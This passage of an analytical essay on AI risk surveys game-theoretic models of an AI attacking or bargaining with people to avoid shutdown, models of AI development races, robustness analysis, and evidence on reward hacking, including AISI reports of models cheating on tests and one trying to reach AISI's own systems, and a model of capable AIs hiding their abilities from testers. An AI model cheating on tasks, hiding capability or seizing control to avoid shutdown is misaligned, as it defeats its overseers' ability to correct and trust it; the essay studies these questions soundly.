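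Two assumptions make attacking look especially good: a takeover always succeeds, and the AI earns as much without people as with them. If a takeover can fail and failure leads to shutdown, then with the numbers above, the AI attacks only if its chance of success is above about 51%, even if attacking is free. If a takeover always succeeds but the AI loses the benefit of human work, it attacks only if it keeps more than about 51% of its income. Losing human work is therefore a weak safeguard, since the AI would accept losing nearly half of its income to be safe from shutdown.

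If people never switch the AI off, *p* is 0 and the gain from attacking is −*C* − 1, which is negative even if *C* is 0. So in this model people could remove the AI's reason to attack by giving up the ability to shut it down, if they could make that commitment binding. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig makes a similar argument, according to *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026). He argues that when each side might be able to eliminate the other, humanity's best option is to surrender first, provided that the AI is likely enough to be cooperative. That condition is essential because an AI that wants our land and power stations has a reason to attack even if it has nothing to fear from us. Saklakov's AI lacks that reason because it gains nothing from human property.

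### Why patience can help or hurt

Patience discourages attack in Thompson's model, because the attacker gains now but loses income later. It encourages attack in Saklakov's model, where the attacker takes a loss now and gains security later. A real AI could face both kinds of consequence, so the next table combines them, which neither paper does. It uses the tribute example with *r* = 0.2, with the added assumption that people might manage to switch the AI off in any period unless it has seized everything.

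| Discount rate | Value of seizure | Value of tribute, no shutdown risk | Value of tribute, 2% shutdown risk per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 0.99 | 20.8 | 40.0 | 13.4 |

With no risk of shutdown, only the least patient AI seizes everything. With a 2% risk, the most patient AI also seizes everything, and restraint is the AI's better option only if its discount rate is between about 0.78 and 0.98. So we can't predict whether an AI will attack just from knowing that it is patient. The off switch also makes people less safe in this model, because it threatens the AI but can't stop an attack. A switch that made attacks likely to fail could make people safer.

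### Could legal rights keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein argue that current law pushes people and misaligned AIs toward conflict. An AI is its developer's property, and a developer has good reason to delete or retrain a system that pursues the wrong goals. An AI that foresees this has good reason to resist. They model the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked. Each cell lists people's payoff first.

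| | AI ignores people | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People ignore the AI | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| People attack | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

The only equilibrium in Salib and Goldstein's game is mutual attack. The game between the armed neighbours A and B also had a peaceful equilibrium, because attacking a peaceful neighbour left the attacker worse off than keeping the peace. Salib and Goldstein chose payoffs for a world in which striking first is an advantage, and they acknowledge that a different game might fit. The conflict is therefore an assumption of their model, which is mainly useful for comparing remedies.

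One remedy is to give AIs a right not to be deleted or have their goals changed. People could still make an AI work for them. In the model, when people exploit an AI and it obeys, this right shifts 1,500 from them to the AI, leaving people with 3,500 and the AI with 1,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by rebelling, which would get it 1,000, and people do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone. But if a lone attacker in the original game gets 3,999 instead of 5,000, no shift is large enough to make the AI obey and still small enough for people to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. Honouring the right also lowers people's payoff each time, so an AI might expect them to abandon it.

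Salib and Goldstein prefer to give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue. A contract not to attack would be worthless, since a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine design. If each bargain is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 bargains each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

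That calculation ignores discounting, which they think would generally only increase the number of bargains needed. But with a constant discount factor γ per round, 3 per round forever is worth 3/(1 − γ), which is more than 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994. If γ is lower, no number of bargains is enough to make the AI prefer trade. If a round takes a day, the AI can value next year's goods at up to about 20% less than today's and still prefer trade. If a round takes a year, it can value them at only up to about 0.06% less.

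Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium after AIs get these rights. If trade is worth only slightly more than 5,000 in total, a side that sees even a small chance of being attacked does better by attacking first. If it thinks an attack is 50% likely, trade must be worth more than 6,000 to keep it peaceful. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting the rights early. People could exploit a weak AI, so giving up that advantage to bargain with it would be a credible sign that they intend to cooperate.

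Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and Israelis given Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade in an experiment became more likely to vote for peace. This supports the idea that trade can change incentives, but all these groups had something to offer one another. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of moderate power, for which attacking people would be risky. Mohseni adds that when an AI no longer needs people, the gains from trade disappear. A law protecting people would then need an enforcer strong enough to control the AI. That enforcer might be another AI, and people's safety would depend on its goals.

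### Why a deal might fail

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so both would usually prefer some peaceful division. The bargaining theory of war is an attempt to explain why they sometimes fight anyway. Salib and Goldstein give an example where a war between people and AI destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side would then get 40% of the original resources from war on average, so both do better with any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%.

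One cause of war is private information. Suppose each side in this example believes it has a 70% chance of winning. Each expects 56% of the resources from a war, and no division can give both that much. They could avoid the war by comparing evidence about their strength, but one side may want to hide its evidence. Mohseni models people who would halt a highly capable AI if they recognised it. If hiding is easy enough and such AIs are not too common, every highly capable AI in the model hides its ability, so testing cannot identify them. This includes AIs that care about people but also value continuing to operate. A rule to stop development at a certain level of capability could therefore make that level harder to detect.

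The other cause is that one side may be unable to make a believable promise. Suppose people have a 70% chance of winning a war today but will have only a 10% chance in five years. War today is worth 56% of the resources to them. In five years it will be worth 8%, so the AI will have no reason to leave them much more than that. It can promise them 60% now, but nothing will force it to keep the promise once it is stronger. People may then attack first, even though both sides would have preferred the promised division. According to Mohseni, Simon Goldstein argues in a separate paper that failures of information and commitment are unusually likely between humans and AI.

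Mohseni recommends creating ways to bind AI to future terms while people can still halt its development, because later terms will reflect its greater power. Even an agreement that both sides keep may be bad for people, because it only has to leave them as well off as they would be if negotiations failed, and that could be much worse than before AI existed. In the example, an AI that waits five years could leave people about 8% of the world's resources without a war.

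### Does conflict mean destruction?

"AI Survival Stories", by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, examines an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The paper considers four ways humanity might survive and raises difficulties for each. Technical barriers could prevent such systems, a ban could prevent them, their goals might not lead them to destroy us, or we might reliably detect and disable dangerous ones.

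Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, disputes their argument that the systems' goals will not save us. Their first point is that developers will build AI workers to serve some people over others, and that these workers will come into significant conflict with humans. Svarc replies that nation states also favour some people and fight others, but we would want to know much more before concluding that they will destroy humanity. We would need to know how they could do it, such as with nuclear weapons, and something about the people who control those weapons.

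Their second point is that instrumental convergence would lead such systems to seek power, even at humanity's expense. Svarc answers that parents need some power to look after their children but don't always have reason to seek more. For the argument to show that such systems would destroy humanity, it needs a much stronger premise, which Svarc calls Instrumental Power Risk: for a wide range of plausible goals, an AI's best way to achieve what it wants overall is to seek power even if that destroys humanity. Svarc finds no defence of this premise in the paper.

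Saklakov's model supplies some of what is missing by giving conditions under which taking control is an AI's best option. But Saklakov assumes that the takeover succeeds and leaves open what happens to people afterward. Svarc's objection is strongest if "destroy" means "kill", but Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also count humanity as destroyed if humans can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny. An AI could bring that about without wanting anyone dead. The taxed or enslaved population in Thompson's third case would probably qualify, although Thompson presents that case as one in which humanity avoids catastrophe.

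### The missing premises

An argument that a misaligned and very powerful AI will attack people needs further premises. The AI must want what people have or fear what they might do. Mohseni agrees that an AI able to get all it wants without taking anything from people could leave them no worse off. An attack must also be likely enough to succeed, and the AI must be able to manage without human work or be willing to lose it. Finally, something must prevent a deal that both sides would prefer, unless the AI is so strong that it would lose almost nothing by fighting.

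The argument for peaceful trade also has gaps. It requires people to keep adding more to the AI's output than the AI could produce with the resources they use, or to remain able to impose losses that matter to it. Their threats to punish, leave or stop working must stay credible as the AI grows stronger, and their power to shut it down must not give it a reason to strike first. Showing that the outcome is safe also requires showing that the terms would be acceptable, since an AI can profit from people who have lost almost everything.

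In Mohseni's model, people who lose all their leverage stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them. How much it must care depends on whether it can always make good use of more resources. If it can, the care required approaches complete alignment as its capability grows, but if its needs have a limit, less is enough.

Researchers could measure at least one of these conditions before the question becomes urgent. Mohseni proposes monitoring how much of the labour, chips and power that AI systems need still depends on people. In the tribute example, a fall in that dependence would mean a higher *r*.

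## Do models of competition show that racing raises the risk?

People are less likely to have to bargain with a misaligned AI if developers build their systems carefully. According to the racing argument, competition may lead all developers to cut corners even if each would rather go slowly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this argument as a game, and later models have changed the game's assumptions one at a time.

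### A race in which caution costs points

Each team has a capability *c*, which it can't change, and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability *s*, the winner's level of precaution, and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between teams. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with all values equally likely. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

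Suppose two teams compete and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both choose the same level of precaution *s*, and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning instead of losing raises its expected payoff by *s* − (1 − *e*)*s* = *es*, so the cut gains the team ε*es*/µ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. At equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *s* = µ/(2*e*), or 1 (complete precaution) if µ/(2*e*) is more than 1.

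With µ and *e* both equal to 1, each team takes half the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, but it would be 0.5 if both took every precaution. So, as the argument claims, both teams would prefer a careful race, but neither has reason to be careful alone.

Now suppose each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rival's, and chooses precautions *s* = *kx* for some constant *k*. It wins if its rival is weaker, which has probability *x*/µ, so cutting precautions by ε lowers its expected payoff by ε*x*/µ. A rival's score rises by only 1 − *k* for each extra unit of capability, so the cut lets the team overtake rivals up to ε/(1 − *k*) more capable than itself. Its chance of winning rises by ε/((1 − *k*)µ), and winning is worth *ekx*. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives *k* = 1/(1 + *e*). Because *s* rises with *x*, the weakest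 teams take the most risk.

If everyone knows both capabilities, the leader's precaution depends on its advantage, Δ. To overtake a leader with precaution *s*, the laggard must drop its own precaution to just below *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth about *s* − Δ to the laggard, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The laggard has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader takes 30% of the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

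### Rivals, hostility and knowledge

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the chance of disaster in each case. These figures come from the paper's general formulas.

| Teams | Hostility *e* | Range of capability µ | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
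| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

Less hostility always makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. The exception is in the last two rows, where five teams that know only their own capabilities are slightly safer than two such teams. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

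More surprisingly, knowledge can raise the risk. In the second row, teams that know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, take every precaution, because they have little reason to think that cutting precautions would change the result. Once teams know their own capabilities, weak teams cut precautions to improve their chances of winning. Once they also know each other's, any two teams that are close in capability have reason to take fewer precautions than each other, however capable they are. Public knowledge is the most dangerous case in the second row, but at the lower hostility in the fourth row it is safer than private knowledge.

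The model's assumptions almost guarantee the result that racing raises the risk. The only drawback of precautions is that they can make a team fall behind in the race, so a team with no rivals would take all of them and never cause a disaster. The model is more useful for showing what makes a race better or worse.

### Luck, waiting and limited resources

In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add chance, so a state with a lower score can win. If a state's score is ahead by *k*, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)), where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 wins 62% of the time when *m* is 5 and 99% of the time when *m* is 50. Races are usually more dangerous when *m* is higher, because a small cut in precautions then greatly raises a state's chance of winning.

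Luck also changes how knowledge affects safety. States that learn each other's capabilities may race harder if they are close and less hard if they are far apart. In an example with hostility of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. States that don't know even their own capability are still at least as safe as states that do.

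Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, hoping that the United States would give up. Instead, the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Proof of the real numbers might have prevented the rush. The story fits the model, but the researchers use only a handful of cases, chosen to illustrate their results, and they acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to measure.

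States can also wait until they understand a technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a race in which knowledge grows over time and either side can deploy early. If the sides are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance, the laggard holds back unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. If the sides are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard gambles while it is behind, and the danger falls when it catches up. Making a technology safer can also increase the danger, because a state may then deploy a version it would once have considered too risky. *The IAEA Solution* suggests a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology.

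In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Adding companies increases total speed and reduces safety. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them, because a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part. For example, a company would race if racing were worth −10 to it and leaving the race to its rivals were worth −15.

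In this model, giving each company more resources makes AGI arrive sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on whether the number of companies is above or below that threshold. According to UChicago Harris (2026), extra resources may improve safety when there are few companies, since each then has enough to move quickly and still be careful.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion from similar reasoning. If a catastrophe would harm both rivals equally, each faces the same harm whether it deploys first or its rival does, so fear of the catastrophe doesn't hold either of them back. This reasoning assumes that the rival will deploy anyway. But in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a company that can credibly commit to moving slowly leads its rivals to slow down too.

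### When would a safety rule help?

In evolutionary models, developers copy strategies that earn more and occasionally try another at random, rather than working out an equilibrium. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses such a model to compare the behaviour that spreads with the behaviour that is best for the group. In the model, enforcing safety helps when careless development spreads even though everyone would do better if all were careful. It does harm when the benefits of speed outweigh the risk, because it then prevents development that would have left the group better off. Which situation applies depends on the probability of a setback and on how long the race lasts.

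In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) describe a race between two companies that lasts nine rounds on average. In each round, a company chooses Safe and advances one step, or Unsafe and advances 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earns more in every round. The company that gets furthest wins a prize of 100, split evenly if they tie, but a winner may suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk.

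Two companies that always choose Safe each earn 59. If the maximum risk is *p*, two companies that always choose Unsafe each earn 68(1 − *p*) on average. If companies must stick to one choice throughout, the effect of a rule requiring Safe depends on *p*.

| Maximum risk *p* | Without a rule | Effect of the rule on the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Below 13% | Both choose Unsafe | Both earn less |
| 13% to 52% | Both choose Unsafe | Both earn more |
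| 52% to 92% | Both Safe and both Unsafe are equilibria | Both earn more if they would otherwise have chosen Unsafe |
| Above 92% | Both choose Safe | None |

The top row is a weak argument against regulating AI, since the calculation counts only what the companies earn. If a setback also killed bystanders, regulation could be worthwhile even if the risk of a setback were much lower.

### Which conclusions survive?

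| Claim | Where it holds | Where it reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility raises the risk | Armstrong and colleagues, Emery-Xu and colleagues, Stafford and colleagues | In none of these models |
| More competitors raise the risk | Armstrong and colleagues in most cases, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Teams know only their own capability, and capability matters a great deal |
| Public knowledge is riskier than private | Very hostile, decisive races | Luck matters more, or hostility is lower and capability matters little |
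| A close race is riskier | Teams that know each other's capability, in Armstrong and colleagues | Very hostile rivals with a capable laggard, in Stafford and colleagues |
| Enforcing safety helps | Han and colleagues, when carelessness spreads but caution is better for the group | Speed is worth more to the group than the risk costs it |

Reducing hostility is therefore the most reliable advice to take from these models. Advice about openness is much less reliable because it depends on whether a small lead is enough to win, and nobody knows how to measure that for AI.

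All the models could still be wrong in the same way. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that existing models mostly assume an arms race or a winner-take-all contest. AI companies might instead share safety tests or profits. The models also leave out the social setting in which developers work.

### Volunteers in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han also had people play their game online. They recruited 471 participants and included 338 in the main analysis. The game had three versions, with maximum risks of 10%, 60% and 90%. The prize was worth £2.

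The equilibria in the table above assume that companies can't react to each other. For their prediction, the researchers also included two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices at equilibrium | Unsafe choices by participants |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 64% |
| 60% | 100% | 56% |
| 90% | 0% | 56% |

People were more careful than predicted when the risk was low and much less careful when it was very high. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made almost no difference (about 0.03 standard deviations), although the researchers had predicted that it would make people more careful. A separate test of the participants' appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. An evolutionary version of the model fits the results best when earnings have only a weak influence on which strategies spread, so the fit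 does little to support the equilibrium.

Participants chose Unsafe more often in the 10% version than in the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation. But the researchers added the 10% version after seeing the first results, with different participants. South Africans made up 69% of participants in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version. The differences between the versions are no longer statistically significant when the analysis controls for nationality and other factors.

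The clearest pattern is that the odds of a participant choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. This makes it more plausible that carelessness can spread between competitors, and perhaps that caution can too. But the researchers found the pattern in an exploratory analysis and warn against reading it as cause and effect.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players have just chosen Safe, participants who are behind choose Unsafe more often, but this is statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses, and only just. After a participant has chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated relationship reverses, and participants who are further ahead are slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

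An experiment like this can show whether people who know the exact rules behave as an equilibrium predicts, and here they mostly didn't. It can't show that competition makes people careless, because every participant had a rival. It also can't show much about how companies or states would treat a shared danger. A setback cost the winner a few pounds and never harmed the loser, so a participant could avoid the risk by coming second, which wouldn't protect anyone from a global catastrophe. Companies and states also face regulators, have reputations to protect, and make decisions over years.

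Language models don't seem to be a good substitute for the volunteers. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading models playing the same game follow extreme policies, while people vary more.

### What developers did in 2026

By 28 July 2026, 1,134 people at frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026). The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in AI development. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call, according to Axios, but the companies continued to compete.

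The models would lead us to expect this, because a company can prefer a slower race for everyone and still have no reason to slow down alone. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita argues that companies may support common rules because the rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. But a company that wanted to keep out new competitors, or to look responsible, might ask for the same rules. We would learn more by checking whether companies shorten their safety tests when a rival releases a new system, and whether they lengthen them when a rival slows down.

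Relations between the United States and China fit the models less well, because in the models both players know that they are in a race and how much each wants to win. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" but find that China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence. If only one side thinks there is a race, its efforts to win could start one, which is why Rendall and colleagues advise the United States not to provoke a race.

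### Is the chance of disaster an input or a result?

Armstrong and colleagues derive the level of precaution from their model, but they assume that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. If such a team instead causes a disaster with probability *d*, the chance of disaster is *d*(1 − *s*). The table below shows the effect of this change, which is not in the paper, for two teams that know nothing, with µ and *e* equal to 1.

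| Danger without precautions (*d*) | Precautions each team takes | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 10% |
| 50% | None | 50% |
| 67% | None | 67% |
| 80% | 25% | 60% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

When *d* is 67% or less, competition leads the teams to take no precautions, so the chance of disaster is the value the modeller assumed. Above 67%, the teams take enough care to lower the risk. Reducing *d* from 100% to 67% therefore makes a disaster more likely. Stafford and colleagues found a similar effect with safer technology.

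The other models also take the level of danger as an input. Fernández Domingos and Han chose the three levels of risk in their experiment, and *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an online essay that disputes the usual description of the race, lets readers set the probability of doom with a slider. This doesn't count against the claim that competition makes developers less careful. But a reader who thinks that even a careless developer has only a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe can accept all these results and still not be worried.

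## How can a model of something that has never happened be checked?

AI has never caused a global catastrophe, so researchers can't compare a model of one with a real case. They can change the model's assumptions to see whether its conclusion still holds, test its premises on existing systems, and extrapolate from weak systems to strong ones. They can also learn from political scientists, who argued for decades about how to test theories of a nuclear war that never took place.

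### Changing the assumptions

Every model contains falsehoods. To deal with this, Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, suggested that biologists study the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways, and trust the conclusions that the models share. Levins called truth the intersection of independent lies. Philosophers now use the term robustness analysis for the practice of checking whether a model's conclusion still holds when its simplifying assumptions change.

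A standard example concerns pests and the predators that eat them. Let *x* be the number of pests and *y* the number of predators. Suppose that pests increase at a rate of *x*(1 − 0.01*y*) a year and predators at a rate of *y*(0.005*x* − 0.5). Both populations are steady at 100. An insecticide that kills a fifth of each population a year changes these rates to *x*(0.8 − 0.01*y*) and *y*(0.005*x* − 0.7), and the steady numbers become 140 pests and 80 predators. So the insecticide leaves more pests than before. This model falsely assumes that pests have nowhere to hide. Lehtinen recounts in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that later modellers let them hide and got the same result, so the result did not depend on that assumption.

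Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010) defend the method in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*. Like Servedio and colleagues, they separate a model's core assumptions from those made for mathematical convenience. For instance, Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry clusters in one region avoids modelling a transport industry by assuming that part of every shipment melts on the way, like an iceberg. Other economists replaced the melting with an ordinary transport cost, also changed the formula for consumer preferences, and still got clustering. That is a reason to think the clustering comes from the model's core mechanism, which combines large-scale production, market power and cheap transport.

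If the conclusion had disappeared, the original result might have been an artifact of assumptions chosen to simplify the mathematics. Alternatively, the changed assumption might describe something that matters in the world, in which case somebody should measure it.

Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011), in *Buyer beware*, think philosophers have greatly exaggerated the power of this method. Modellers never manage to vary every false assumption, so a family of models can all give the same wrong result because of a false assumption they share. One of their examples is a theorem that different kinds of auction raise the same revenue on average. The theorem holds under many changes to its assumptions, but it fails if what one bidder knows affects what the item is worth to another, as when companies bid for an oil field that each has surveyed separately.

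In *Robustness analysis disclaimer* (2012), Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that economists already know that the auction theorem depends on this assumption and that the assumption is often false. They add that no model can eliminate all its idealisations, so a critic who demands this rules out models altogether. But they concede that robustness isn't empirical confirmation, and that the method makes sense only when the core assumptions are at least reasonably realistic. This concession is a minor problem for economists, who can study plenty of real cities, but a much more serious one in a debate about AI, where the core assumptions describe agents that nobody has built.

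In 2025, McLoone, Orzack and Sober raised the more abstract objection that a theorem was true before anyone proved it. Standard probability theory assumes that people already know every logical truth, so proving one can't change what they should believe. Lehtinen replies that real modellers don't know every logical truth, and that they learn something when a suspicious assumption turns out to be unnecessary. This seems right, though what they learn is still about the model.

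### Are the proxy theorems robust?

The world of happiness and beauty is simple enough to test. People start at (3, 3), which is worth 6, and a robot maximises happiness as far as the rules allow. Neth worked out the first two variations in the table below, and the third uses the wrong weights that Cross and colleagues study. Neither paper includes the last two.

| Change to the model | True utility at the end | Are people worse off? |
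|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | Yes |
| True utility squeezed between 0 and 1 | 0.986, down from 0.998 | Yes |
| People start at (2, 2), worth 4 | 4.25 | No |
| The proxy includes beauty at half its correct weight | 6.47 | No |
| Happiness and beauty have separate budgets (2ˣ and 2ʸ at most 10 each) | 6.32 | No |
| Happiness can't exceed one and a half times beauty | 6.37 | No |

With separate budgets, the robot gains nothing by taking from beauty, so it leaves beauty at 3. When happiness depends on beauty, the robot has to keep beauty at about 2.55 to maximize happiness. The result therefore depends on the single budget and the independence of the attributes, and a defender of the argument can't treat them as mere simplifications. We would have to measure whether the things people value compete for resources in this way, and how much they depend on one another.

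The theorem about neglected attributes is more robust in another respect. Neth notes that it requires the proxy to rise with every attribute the proxy mentions but doesn't require true utility to do so. The theorem therefore also covers measures that people use only because they tend to accompany something valuable.

The theorems about imperfect objectives give stronger support together than any one of them does alone. The railway yard and the calculation of how much information a safe objective needs don't involve a budget, yet strong optimisation can do harm in both. This is the kind of agreement Levins wanted, because the simplifications are different. But the theorems all assume an agent that gets close to the highest possible score on a fixed objective. If trained systems don't act like that, the theorems could all be correct but irrelevant. Another proof won't settle whether trained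 systems act this way, but experiments might.

### Measuring over-optimisation

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of human judgement and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimised a language model's answers for the smaller models' scores. They did this either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-*n*, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the researchers keep the one the smaller reward model scores highest.

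Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. The gain in true score closely followed these curves:

- best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Here α and β are numbers fitted to the data. Both curves rise and then fall. The first peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. On the second, the gain falls back to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Larger proxies allowed more improvement before the decline. Using a larger language model with the same proxy brought smaller gains but did not increase over-optimisation.

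The researchers found that the true score rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder, as the theory suggests, in a system much like the ones companies were training. If the true score had kept rising with the proxy however hard they optimised, that would have been evidence against the premise that strong optimisation exploits errors in an objective. The result is limited because the worst possible outcome in the experiment was bad text. Later work found ways to reduce the decline, such as the repeated rounds of fresh preferences that Wolf and colleagues tested in 2025.

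Researchers now also count how often agents that use tools cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave 13 leading models tasks with many steps, such as analysing logs or speeding up a program. DeepSeek-V3 exploited a flaw in the task 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning to the same base model, did so 13.9% of the time. This comparison is one of the closest tests of the proxy theorems, because the models share a base and R1-Zero was optimised much more for checkable rewards. The test is imperfect because only DeepSeek-V3 was also trained to be a helpful assistant.

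Optimisation doesn't always have this effect. The research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and expected reinforcement learning to teach models to use them. *Investigating reward hacking* reports that the group's Qwen models learned to do so very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for exploits. When trained on examples instead, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carried the use of exploits from one problem to another much more readily than Qwen models did. A flaw in the objective can go unexploited for a long time if the system being trained rarely finds it.

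### Does misbehaviour rise with capability?

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often AI agents cheat. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the company tested agents on 25 scenarios in which they could get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The simplest proxy models, in which more optimisation power eventually means more harm, might lead one to expect the opposite pattern, with the most capable systems cheating the most.

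The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked at whether cheating varies with capability in tests where models must find hidden text by hacking into a simulated system within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five models tried to cheat some of the time, but the rate didn't clearly rise or fall with capability. GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI concludes that cheating depends a great deal on how developers train a model, not just on how capable it is.

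These results refute the claim that more capable models always cheat more, but not the proxy theorems, in which the objective stays the same while the agent gets stronger. When we compare products from different companies, the objective changes too. A company may have fixed the flaws in its scoring or trained its model not to exploit them. A stronger model can also do more tasks honestly and so has less need to cheat. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, even models that had almost never cheated did so more often when the tasks became harder, which fits this explanation. A proper test of the theorems would use one model and one flawed objective and vary only the amount of optimisation.

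A cheating rate also measures something different from the loss in the theorems. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the scope of the task or against the rules. A chatbot that learns to flatter its users can become much less useful without breaking any rule, and a model that breaks a rule by looking up an answer online may do no damage. In one AISI test, a mistake in the set-up made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to access AISI's own systems. It failed and did no damage, but a table of rates counts this attempt the same as looking up an answer.

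Even a low rate of cheating can matter if agents have many opportunities to cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's target as "very close to 0%". If an agent has a 0.8% chance of cheating on each task and the tasks are independent, it has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks.

A rate of zero wouldn't prove that the agent had the right objective either. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall an agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level in training. The agent learned to run to the right. Counting its mistakes in training wouldn't have revealed this, because it made none. Sometimes a model's written reasoning reveals the wrong objective. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a model that planned to "circumvent verify to always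 return true". But the models AISI tested often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning.

### From small systems to large ones

Gao and colleagues also made a prediction. They chose their best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fitted when they tried 60,000. An engineer deciding how far to optimize a similar system could reasonably rely on the formula.

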